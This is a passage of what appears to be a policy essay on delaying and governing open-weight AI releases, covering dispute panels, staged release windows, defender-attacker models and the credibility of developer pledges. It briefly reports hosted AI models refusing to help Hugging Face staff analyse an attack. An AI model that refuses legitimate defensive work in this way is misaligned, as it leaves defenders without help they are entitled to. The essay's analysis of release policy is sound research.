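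| Government institute | May know about threats that companies do not | Foreign companies may not trust it | Advising on how much harm a crossing would cause |
| Arbitration panel | Both sides can help to choose it | Needs technical members and time to assemble | Final decision on a disputed model |

DeepSeek's AI Technology Ethics Committee is an example of the first type. Yicai Global reports that it must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of the teams that manage releases.

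Keeping those teams apart protects the evaluators from some pressure, but the committee that receives their results includes product and operations staff with commercial goals. If each of the seven teams sent one member, security and policy would have two votes out of seven and could easily be outvoted. The company could give the security member a veto, or let any two members send a case to an outside decision-maker. Outside experts attend only by invitation, so the committee may hear little from them in the cases where it most needs their advice.

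Mills found that some employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The delay to its next model supports that, but another company, or the same company with less money, might not hold back. An agreement could let safety staff send a written dissent directly to the outside decider. This would place little burden on a company that was acting properly.

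An arbitration panel would suit an agreement between American and Chinese developers better than a government institute from either country. Each side could choose one member, and those two members could choose a third. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to recognise foreign arbitration awards. A court could probably help the winner collect money, but it would rarely act quickly enough to stop an upload. The parties would have to choose the members in advance, because finding three qualified people could take up much of a two-month hold.

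### What anti-doping rules can teach

Sport has faced the same kind of dispute for decades. Some substances are allowed up to a threshold, and a laboratory has to decide whether an athlete's sample exceeds it, using a measurement that always has some error. The World Anti-Doping Agency therefore sets a decision limit above the threshold. For salbutamol, an asthma drug, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and the decision limit is 1,200. The laboratory reports a violation only when its measurement is above the decision limit, which gives at least 95% confidence that the true amount exceeds the threshold.

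With this margin, laboratories will miss some athletes who are slightly over the threshold, but very few athletes below it will be charged because of measurement error. The decision rule gives the same result if wrongly accusing an athlete is 20 times as bad as missing a violation, because a charge then requires a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. For open weights, wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly withholding one, so the margin belongs below the threshold. In the earlier example, a rule modelled on anti-doping would withhold a model only at 17 or more successes out of 40, while a rule with the margin below the threshold would withhold it at 8 or more.

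Disputes over releasing weights differ from disputes in sport partly in what can be undone. The Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva gave a sample in December 2021, and the laboratory reported a banned heart drug more than six weeks later, during the Beijing Winter Olympics. A panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport let her compete while the case continued, partly because missing the Games would have caused her irreparable harm. In January 2024 the court disqualified her, and the team gold medal went to the United States. Sports authorities could correct the results two years later, even though they could not give the other skaters a medal ceremony in Beijing. If a panel let a developer publish weights on the same reasoning, a later ruling against the developer would have almost no effect.

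Several anti-doping procedures would still work well for disputes over AI models. Officials seal each athlete's sample in two bottles, and if the first tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to test the second. For a model, the file's hash and a reserve of unused questions would serve the same purpose. In sport, a second result that fails to confirm the first normally clears the athlete. For a model, it should only count as more data, because a model that fails a dangerous task once may succeed later. Athletes who refuse to give a sample can face the same ban as those who fail a test, and a developer that refuses a retest should have to withhold the weights.

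The Court of Arbitration for Sport is independent of the laboratories. At the Olympics it sets up a temporary division that aims to rule within 24 hours. It can work that fast because its arbitrators are already at the Games and the rules on evidence are settled. A standing panel for AI releases could probably rule within days on whether testers had followed the procedure, but it would need longer if the parties disagreed about what a new test measured.

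The comparison is weakest on measurement. The amount of salbutamol in a sample does not depend on who tests it, and accredited laboratories use common methods with well-known errors. A model's score depends on the tester's skill, tools and patience, and AI testers have no equivalent accreditation. The size of their errors is therefore also disputed, much as American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of underground nuclear explosions. Until several teams have tested the same models and compared results, the parties should leave a wider margin than sampling noise alone would require.

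## Releasing weights after a closed window

A developer that has tested a model and found no reason to withhold it can still wait before publishing the weights. During a closed window, only selected users or hosted customers can use the model. Usually, the developer first gives access to a few vetted partners, such as security companies, then opens hosted access to everyone, and finally publishes the weights. The developer can stop or return to an earlier stage at any point before publication.

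During a closed window, the developer can learn from what people try to do with the hosted model, and defenders can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. The defenders' fixes make a release less harmful even if the developer learns nothing.

### Windows that developers have used

The best-known early example of a closed window is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that wrote text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it worried about misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It published a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version. Before that release, two recent computer science graduates published their own replication of it. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence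 of misuse, which could mean that the delay prevented misuse or that there had been little danger to begin with.

Recent windows have been much shorter.

| Model | Announced | Weights promised | Weights published | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | No date | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | In roughly two weeks | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |
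| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 27 October | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 (24 October in Beijing) | By 4 November | 4 November 2026 (5 November in Beijing) | 12 days |

Of the three 2026 windows, Z.ai's had the clearest safety purpose. The company said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than expected and that it wanted to do more safety evaluation and hardening before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and that broader access and the hosted service followed. They give no dates for the partner stage.

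Press reports disagree about whether Z.ai kept to its schedule. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, writes that the announced date passed without a release, while ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that the company kept its promise. ilSoftware.it's account seems right, since Z.ai promised the weights in roughly two weeks and published them after exactly 14 days.

It is less clear that 14 days were enough. Z.ai had used its systems to look for flaws in open-source software and reported 2,436 in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 were public when the model launched, and that thousands were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.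 Some projects may have quietly fixed their flaws before 28 August, but many probably had not. From that day, anyone with enough computing power could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws.

Mistral released its weights two days late, and they differed from the ones customers had been using because Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks during the preview. It also worked with security companies to evaluate the model in that period. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral also reports large gains in defensive hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as attack. Some of what Mistral learned from hosted use was therefore about a weaker model than the one it released.

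news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported at launch that Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November, and Moonshot published them on that date. It had published the weights of the previous model, Kimi K3, 11 days after announcing it. Moonshot and Mistral both named a date in advance, so their windows look more like ordinary product launches than safety measures. A window also benefits the developer commercially, because no other company can sell hosted access until the weights are out.

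All three 2026 releases came within two days of the announced date, but these companies had promised to publish, which they wanted to do anyway. Under a release agreement, they would promise not to publish before a set date, even if a rival released first. These cases do not show whether they would keep that promise.

### What each stage is for

Thinking Machines makes the fullest case for staged release. Like Tse and colleagues, it argues that the safety of a release depends on the world around the model as well as on the model. The company would choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, and use what it learns to decide on the next one.

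Each stage has a different purpose. Early hosted access lets defenders look for weaknesses and patch them, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. Next, vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build their own tools. The winning team in a US military research agency's AI hacking competition fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers can also study the model's internal workings. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how easily refusals can be removed only because they could examine open weights directly. Finally, monitored public access shows what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone.

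Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in the middle stages. But its argument for them is reasonable, since they give people much of the benefit of open weights while the company can monitor users and cut off their access. The company also acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each time access widens, more people who might misuse the models get in too.

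Monitored access probably gives a misleading picture of the most dangerous users. An attacker who knows the weights will be out in three weeks has little reason to reveal a plan on a server the developer is watching, so evidence from a short window would mostly be about careless or impatient people. This is a smaller problem if users don't know when or whether the weights will come out.

### The race between defenders and attackers

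Commey's paper has a simple model of whether a window gives defenders a useful head start. Selected defenders get the model at the beginning of the window, but they are protected only when they have finished deploying something with it, such as a patch. Meanwhile, attackers are looking for a substitute, for example by stealing weights, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. The head start counts only if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. The probability of this is

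μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that one side or the other finishes before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95. On average, a defender would then need about five months to deploy and an attacker a little over a year to find a substitute. With a 21-day window, the first part is 0.72 and the second is 0.18, so the probability is about 13%. With a six-month window, it is about 60%. This probability is also the average share of the selected defenders who would finish in time.

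These values are assumptions, so the table below also shows results for other values. In the third column, three rivals might each publish an equally capable model at an average rate of one a year, which raises λ to 3.95. In the last column, defenders need only a month on average, so μ is 12.

| Length of window | Commey's values | Three rivals may also publish | Defenders deploy in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
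| 12 days | 8% | 7% | 32% |
| 21 days | 13% | 12% | 49% |
| 90 days | 42% | 31% | 89% |
| Six months | 60% | 37% | 93% |
| One year | 70% | 39% | 93% |

In a window of a few weeks, the defenders' speed matters a great deal, while the attackers' speed makes almost no difference because they are unlikely to find a substitute in that time. A developer that wants to keep its window short should therefore focus on helping defenders work faster, for example by paying for patches or lending engineers to small software projects. In a window of six months or more, the main limit is that attackers may find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders are slow (μ = 0.5), attackers find a substitute in three months on average (λ = 4), and even a one-year window succeeds only about 11% of the time.

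The formula probably overstates the benefit of short windows. It assumes that a defender who has not yet finished is equally likely to finish on any day, including the first. Real patches need testing and distribution, so if the fastest possible deployment takes a month, no defender can finish within a 21-day window. The formula also leaves out patches that do not work and leaks by the selected defenders, either of which would make the head start smaller. On the other hand, it does not count the harm that a patch still prevents when it arrives after the attackers have found a substitute.

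### When a delay holds back defenders more than attackers

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal a model or get a foreign one, while a small hospital would have to wait. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, withholding gives the attackers an advantage while it lasts. Commey calls this asymmetric proliferation.

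His illustrative values describe such a case. Attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average, and defenders outside the selected group after 1.43 years. If the developer withholds the model for a year, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders will have found one. Publishing at the start would give access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, publishing helps the defenders more.

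Other values reverse this result. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders quickly (λ = 1.5), and publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year. The result can also reverse when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is more useful for attack than for defence.

Publishing the weights helps casual attackers most. Someone with little skill or money may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model. Whether withholding protects people therefore depends on who would do most of the harm. Withholding mostly deprives defenders of the model if the main threat is governments with their own models, but it helps if the threat is thousands of people who could do nothing without a download, even when it doesn't slow down any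 government.

Defenders can also lack access to a commercially available model, as Hugging Face's staff did when hosted models refused to help them analyse the July attack. Commey is cautious about this case because nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get them lifted.

Some people can use published weights sooner than others. The files for Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and would still take up about 1.4 terabytes if heavily compressed. Moonshot recommended a cluster of at least 64 AI chips for the model's predecessor. A well-funded attacker could run such a model within days, but a hospital would have to wait for a company to host it or for someone to make a smaller version. When Commey added delays of this kind to his baseline, publishing immediately beat a defender-first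 window only if defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers.

### How windows compare with other policies

Commey also compares four policies by their overall effect on society, counting ordinary benefits, defence, misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. The policies are hosted access only, a window followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. With his baseline values, a window followed by publication scores best, and immediate publication with safeguards is a close second.

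He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the amount of casual misuse, the speed of substitution and the benefits of open weights. He repeated this with wider ranges for every input.

| Policy | Score at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best | The same, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once with safeguards | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Window, then publish with safeguards | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
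| Hosted access only | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

These shares show how much of a chosen range favours each policy, not the probability that the policy is right, and they depend heavily on the range chosen. The hosted-access-only policy's share rose from 8% in the narrowest ranges to 32% in the widest. The window came first in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its lead was less than 0.01, about a fifth of its lead at the baseline.

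The case for never publishing the weights depended most on the amount of casual misuse. Offering only hosted access was the best option in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38% in the highest quarter. Nobody has good figures for that misuse, which Commey lists among the quantities researchers still need to measure.

Two of the assumptions seem too favourable to publication after a wait. The first is that, at the baseline, safeguards built into the published model deter 62% of casual misuse. That looks high when people can download thousands of models with the refusals already removed. Weaker safeguards would count against publishing, whether immediately or after a window. The second is that published weights are equally valuable whenever they arrive. The best window at the baseline is 1.72 years. If the tasks that open-weight models can handle keep doubling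 in length every four months, as Mozilla estimates, newer models would by then handle tasks more than 30 times as long, and few people would still want the old one.

Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. In the cases he reports in detail, the best window is usually zero, a few days, or close to two years. Windows of two or three weeks, like those in the table of cases, are hard to justify in his model as a head start for defenders. They make more sense as a last check on the AI model, which Commey's model leaves out because in it the developer learns nothing while waiting.

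### Ending on a date or on a condition

A window that ends on a fixed date is easy to agree on and to check. Customers can plan for it, and anyone can see whether a developer published early. But the window ends whether or not defenders are ready, and a developer that has announced a date has a reason to play down bad news as the date approaches.

Commey recommends tying the end of a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source software that other programs depend on, and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy a fix. Thinking Machines also wants to use evidence to decide when to widen access, though it has not yet settled what evidence would be enough. For GLM-5.3, one condition could have been that the affected projects had fixed most of the 1,097 more serious flaws.

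The wait depends heavily on the share of defenders that must be ready. With Commey's baseline value for deployment time, 80% of the selected defenders would finish after nearly eight months, and 95% after more than 14 months. If they needed only a month on average, 80% would finish in seven weeks. Requiring every defender to be ready would in practice ban the release, because some software has no one left to maintain it.

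Conditions also create problems of trust. If the developer decides when the condition is met, it can end the window whenever it likes. The selected defenders have an incentive to prolong it, because early access to a strong model gives a security company an advantage over its competitors. Such a company could report slow progress to keep that advantage. Someone with no stake in the release date, such as the neutral evaluator that runs the tests, would have to check the milestones.

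Combining the two seems best. The agreement could set a minimum period, allow release once that period has passed and the milestones are met, and add a final date in case the milestones are never met. On the final date, the weights should be released by default, since the window applies only to models that testers have already found below the capability thresholds. If hosted use has produced evidence that the model is more dangerous than the tests showed, the parties can withhold the weights under the ordinary dispute procedure.

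The parties also need rules for events during the window. If someone outside the agreement publishes an equally capable model, the window should normally end early because attackers can use that model instead. Commey would also review a release decision after a large fall in the cost of running models, or if defenders fail to deploy the protections they promised. A developer that improves its model during the window, as Mistral did, should have to repeat the tests on the version it will publish. If the new version is much more capable in a dangerous area, the window should start again, since defenders have been preparing for a weaker model.

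### Separate windows or a common one

So far, each developer has set its own window. This is simple and raises no problem with competition law, but a developer that waits alone gives its rivals time to take its customers. Competition probably helps keep windows short, though it can't explain all the drop from GPT-2's 264 days, since OpenAI was not selling hosted access to GPT-2 and had less reason to hurry.

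Separate windows also leave defenders less time, because the first equally capable release ends the head start for everyone if attackers can use any developer's model. The third column of the table on defenders' chances shows the size of the effect. With a six-month window, the chance that defenders finish first is 37% if three rivals are free to publish, and 60% if they all agree to wait. With a 21-day window, the figures are 12% and 13%. A common window is therefore nearly essential for delays of several months but would add very little security for delays of only a few weeks.

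The parties would have to decide when a common window starts. If it starts when each developer announces its model, every developer waits equally long, however far behind the frontier it is. The window could instead start when defenders first get access to a given level of ability from any developer, including closed ones. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so with a nine-month window their developers would wait only another two to five months. However, this works only if closed developers let enough defenders use their models, including defenders in other countries, and if those models do not refuse defensive work.

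A common window could also let the parties act as a cartel. While it lasts, nobody can download the new models, so every party can charge more for hosted access. The parties would share a financial reason to lengthen the window, regardless of the risk from the models. An agreed maximum length would limit this, as would a rule that only the testers can extend a window, and only for a stated danger. Regulators would probably want both before accepting an agreement between competitors to delay their products.

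The parties could get some of the benefit without agreeing on dates, by sharing the work of preparing defenders. Each developer now picks its own partners and contacts software projects itself, so a volunteer who maintains a popular program might get separate reports about the same flaw from several companies. A single body could collect the findings, remove duplicates and send them to the right people. In July 2026 the United States announced such a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check and rank flaws found with AI and pass them to the defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixes the flaws, so Gold Eagle's effect on defenders' speed is still unknown. Chinese developers may also hesitate to send it their findings. If a body that both sides trusted cut the average deployment time from five months to one, a 21-day window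 would protect about half of the selected defenders in time instead of an eighth.

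## Whether a pledge not to release can be believed

Every arrangement described so far, from a two-week hold to a permanent cap, depends on developers not publishing files that they could publish at any moment. Commey's comparison of release policies, for example, assumes that a developer can commit to the policy and timing it announces. In practice this is hard, because nothing a developer does today stops it from publishing the weights tomorrow. The irreversibility of release makes it harder, since a promise to withhold the weights has to be kept every day and publishing them once breaks it permanently.

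### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain by visibly and irreversibly giving up a choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who claims that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller can see that any higher price would leave the buyer worse off than not buying.

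Any promise is hard to believe when the person making it could gain by breaking it. Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden, allows a company to borrow money. Without it, lenders would have only the company's promise to repay.

Some commitments are physical, such as a time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff from threats because they cannot open the vault. Developers have no equivalent, since a company that sells hosted access needs the weights on its servers and so can always publish them. In Schelling's closest example, two countries agree not to use an island for military purposes, and they may have to make it useless to be sure of each other. A developer could similarly remove a dangerous ability from its model, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That makes the promise easier to believe only if the developer doesn't also keep an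 unfiltered version, and Moonshot had one for comparison.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government may abandon a plan that was the best available when it was made, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a government doesn't want people to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build levees there. Once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build. The announcement was useful only for its effect on people's decisions, so after they have decided, even a far-sighted government has no reason to stick to it.

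A pledge to withhold weights can fail because the developer has more to gain from breaking it once rivals also hold back. Suppose a developer promises not to publish any model above a certain level of hacking ability, hoping that its rivals will do the same, and they do. The promise has now had its effect, and the developer could win far more users by publishing than before, because nobody else is offering a comparable download. Rivals who understand this may not hold back in the first place.

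Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that the policymaker cannot revise just because revision has become attractive. By contrast, all 12 company safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provide for their own revision. Allowing revision is sensible when knowledge of the risks changes so quickly, but it means that each promise lasts only until the company decides otherwise.

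Vague promises are also hard to believe, because nobody can tell whether the company has kept them. Schelling, who worked on the Marshall Plan, says the agency running it announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set the basic amounts before any increase or cut, so no country could have worked out afterwards whether it had gained or lost. A pledge to withhold "dangerous" models has the same problem if it doesn't state a threshold.

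### What holds an agreement together without a court

If no court will enforce an agreement in time, it lasts only while each party prefers to keep it. According to Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party leaves when its immediate gain from leaving exceeds the value it expects from staying. Telser's 1987 chapter of the same title explains that the other parties' only remedy is to end the agreement once they discover the violation.

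A simple game gives a condition under which a pledge not to release can be believed. Suppose two developers each decide every month whether to publish a strong model. Their payoffs include profit and the value each places on public safety.

- *R*, the reward, is what each gets in a month when both withhold.
- *T*, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a month when it publishes and the other withholds.
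- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets in a month when both publish.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is how much a payoff next month is worth compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1.

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Each developer withholds until the other publishes, and then publishes in every later month. A developer that always keeps the agreement receives *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). One that breaks it receives *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

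*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *R* = 3, *T* = 8 and *P* = 2, the right-hand side is 5/6, or about 0.83. A developer that publishes gains 5 units in the first month and loses 1 unit in every later month. A monthly *δ* of 0.99, which makes a payoff a year away worth about 89% of one today, is easily high enough. The pledge is believable even though neither side trusts the other.

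The condition assumes that the other developer responds a month later. In *On International Cooperation*, a review of the economics of climate agreements, Harstad (2024) notes that a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Everyone notices a release on the day it happens, which is an advantage over agreements about pollution or safety testing. But if the other developer needed three months to prepare its own model, the cheater would collect *T* three times, and the condition would become *δ*³ ≥ 0.83, so *δ* would have to be at least 0.94.

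### How irreversible release changes the condition

In the basic game, punishment ends the cheater's advantage after one month. The advantage from a release probably lasts longer. Programmers build tools around the first strong model they can download, and companies fine-tune it on their own data, so some of them will stay with it when rivals catch up. If this raises *P* for the cheater from 2 to 2.5, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 5/5.5, or about 0.91. The later loss is now only half a unit a month, so a developer must be much more patient for it to outweigh the same gain of 5.

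Outsiders make a bigger difference. Suppose that each month there is a 25% chance that a company outside the agreement publishes an equally capable model. There is then little point in withholding, so both developers publish, whether or not one has already broken the pledge. A future month therefore counts only if no outsider has caught up by then, and the chance that none does is 75% each month. The effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74. That is below both 0.83 and 0.91, so each developer does better by publishing immediately. If the cheater kept some of its advantage after the outsider's release, the pledge would be even weaker.

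With a 25% monthly chance of catching up, an outsider takes four months on average, which is similar to the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones. The pledge holds only if outsiders take, on average, more than about six months when *P* is 2, or more than about 12 months when *P* is 2.5.

A breach also does less harm if outsiders are close behind, because it makes the capability public only about four months early. So the pledges that are hardest to believe often matter least. If the parties are years ahead of everyone else, the calculation is more favourable to keeping the pledge, but the temptation to break it is probably greater too. With *T* at 20, *R* at 3 and *P* at 2, the condition is *δ* ≥ 0.94, which two patient companies with no close competitors could still meet.

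The payoffs are invented, and real companies would not know each other's. A start-up that may run out of money has less reason to care about next year than a company like Amazon. If it has a 10% chance of closing each month, its effective *δ* is about 0.89 even without any outside competition. Its rivals may not know how likely it is to close, and it has good reason not to tell them.

### Why "we will all release too" is a poor threat

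In the game, if one developer publishes, the other punishes it by publishing as well. A price war works the same way but at least benefits customers, whereas publishing more dangerous models harms the public, which had no part in the breach.

A threat to release weights in retaliation would also harm the company making it. Schelling describes threats of this kind, which the person making them would not want to carry out either before or after the event. A developer that withheld its weights because it feared a biological attack would have to publish a second dangerous model to punish the company that released the first. The second release would usually add less risk than the first, but it could still make the dangerous ability cheaper to use. The developer would also give up its advantage in hosted access. If it cares about the danger, rivals will doubt that it would carry out the threat.

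A threat to publish if another developer breaks the agreement would be more believable from a developer that cares mainly about market share, because it would want to publish anyway to win back its users. But the threat would add no deterrence, because the other developer would already have expected this competition when it decided to break the agreement.

The remaining developers would also be under pressure to forgive a company that broke its pledge. Schelling observes that after a threat has failed, both sides have a reason to find a way out of it. The developers might prefer to negotiate a new agreement covering the next generation of models, and a company that expected this would worry less about punishment. One model in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) allows only punishments that the parties would not want to bargain away. Under this restriction,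 agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. One country's cheating does only a little damage to each of the others, so they can credibly threaten only a mild response.

Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into small ones, each tied to an act that leads up to the one being deterred. To stop a man from kicking a dog, Schelling would threaten a modest punishment for each step the man took towards the dog. The steps towards a release include missing the deadline for giving notice, refusing a retest and announcing a publication date before the testers have finished. The other developers could respond to each one by withholding something small, such as shared test questions or early findings about software flaws. They would probably carry out these threats, since doing so would do them little harm and could be reversed, and they would act while the weights were still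 private. Bonds and fines are another way to punish a developer without publishing anything.

Promises can also be split into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Either might keep their own money after the other has paid, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks much. Developers could likewise begin with two-week holds on models that are not very dangerous and lengthen the holds as trust grows.

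Keeping agreements when little is at stake is useful practice, but it is weak evidence that a developer would keep one when much more is at stake. If publishing early would raise a developer's payoff only from 3 to 4, it would keep the agreement at any discount factor *δ* above 0.5. Even a long record of doing so would not show that it would keep the agreement if the payoff from publishing early were 20. Publishing the weights also can't be split into smaller steps, because a single release is enough to make them public.

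### How many developers have to sign

Barrett's other model predicts how many countries would join an agreement that any member could leave at any time. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example with ten identical countries that share a resource. Members choose the pollution cuts that maximise their combined benefit, while each non-member maximises its own.

| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider |
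|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

If four countries have joined, each receives 5,600, but one that left would receive 6,200 as an outsider to the remaining three. The agreement therefore shrinks to three members, where leaving brings no gain. All ten countries would do far better if they all joined, receiving 20,000 each, but any one of them could then get 32,600 by leaving.

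Harstad shows that the limit of three follows from the equations economists often choose for costs and benefits. Other assumptions allow larger groups, and real agreements are often much larger than the model predicts. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about free riding than as a forecast of how many developers would sign.

Withholding a model helps very little if someone else publishes one just as dangerous, whereas a country that cuts its pollution helps a little whatever other countries do. An agreement among three developers could therefore achieve almost nothing if it left out a strong rival.

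This is why many environmental treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that know they would be tempted to free ride accept a rule that restricts them. The FAO figures suggest that they accept it because it removes the gain from staying out. Without the rule, the tenth country would get 20,000 as a member and 32,600 as an outsider. If the treaty needs all ten countries, the tenth would still get 20,000 by joining but only 3,800 by staying out, because there would be no treaty.

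*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested this idea in economic experiments in which players first voted on the minimum number of participants. In theory, players should choose the most efficient size and an agreement of that size should form. The rule was highly effective in the experiments. But the experiments were about forming an agreement, and developers would still have to keep theirs once they had a model they were tempted to release.

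A minimum number also protects the pledge by reducing the number of outsiders who could catch up. In Commey's model, the rates at which separate sources produce a substitute add together. Suppose the 25% monthly chance in the earlier example comes from five outside developers, each with a 5.6% monthly chance of producing a substitute. The table shows what happens as they join the agreement.

| Developers still outside | Monthly chance that one catches up | Effective *δ* | Enough if the bar is 0.83? | Enough if it is 0.91? |
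|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.74 | No | No |
| 4 | 21% | 0.79 | No | No |
| 3 | 16% | 0.83 | Just short | No |
| 2 | 11% | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 6% | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |

The first two developers to join make no difference to whether the pledge holds, but the next two do. A developer that signed first would therefore take a risk for nothing unless the others followed. Having the agreement take effect only once a minimum number have signed removes that risk. The table does not account for the chance that each new party might break the agreement.

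The minimum for the agreement to take effect should depend on who signs as well as how many. Ten small developers would not make up for the absence of Moonshot or DeepSeek. The agreement could instead take effect once every developer that has published a model within, say, six months of the best open-weight model has signed. That would give the last developer to sign a lot of bargaining power, so the parties might have to allow one developer to stay out.

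The agreement could also lapse if a member left, but this threat is not always believable either. In the FAO example, if one of the ten countries left, the other nine would get 16,600 each by continuing and 3,800 each if the treaty collapsed, so they would be tempted to waive the rule. Developers would have less reason to waive it, because they would have little left to protect once a former member had published an equally capable model.

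### What developers have done with their pledges

The strongest evidence that a pledge not to release can be believed would be a developer keeping its promise to withhold weights while a rival gained from publishing its own. None of the best-known recent cases fits this description.

| Decision | Relevant earlier promise | Cost to the company | Other reasons for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays gpt-oss, July 2025 | To publish the weights | Less than four weeks | Avoiding a faulty release |
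| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | To pause if safeguards were inadequate | Loss of trust | Competitors might not pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | To limit severe risks before deployment | Income from a new leading model | Customers need agents that follow instructions |
| Alibaba keeps back its flagship Qwen weights, November 2026 | None known | Downloads and goodwill | Hosted sales and possible export rules |

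Anthropic is the clearest example of a company dropping a pledge. In a December 2025 comparison, METR counted it among eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development of a model. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

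A reasonable argument for the change is that, when rivals are close behind, one company's pause delays a dangerous capability only briefly and hands the lead to companies that may be less careful. A release pledge fails in the game for the same reason when outsiders catch up quickly. But companies usually must choose between safety and competition when rivals are close, so a pledge with this exception stops binding when people most need to rely on it. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and Schelling warns that visible loopholes of this kind weaken a commitment.

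Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model by two months, a delay that the new policy might not have required. The postponement is good evidence of caution, but it gives rivals little to rely on, because Anthropic made the decision alone and could have decided not to wait.

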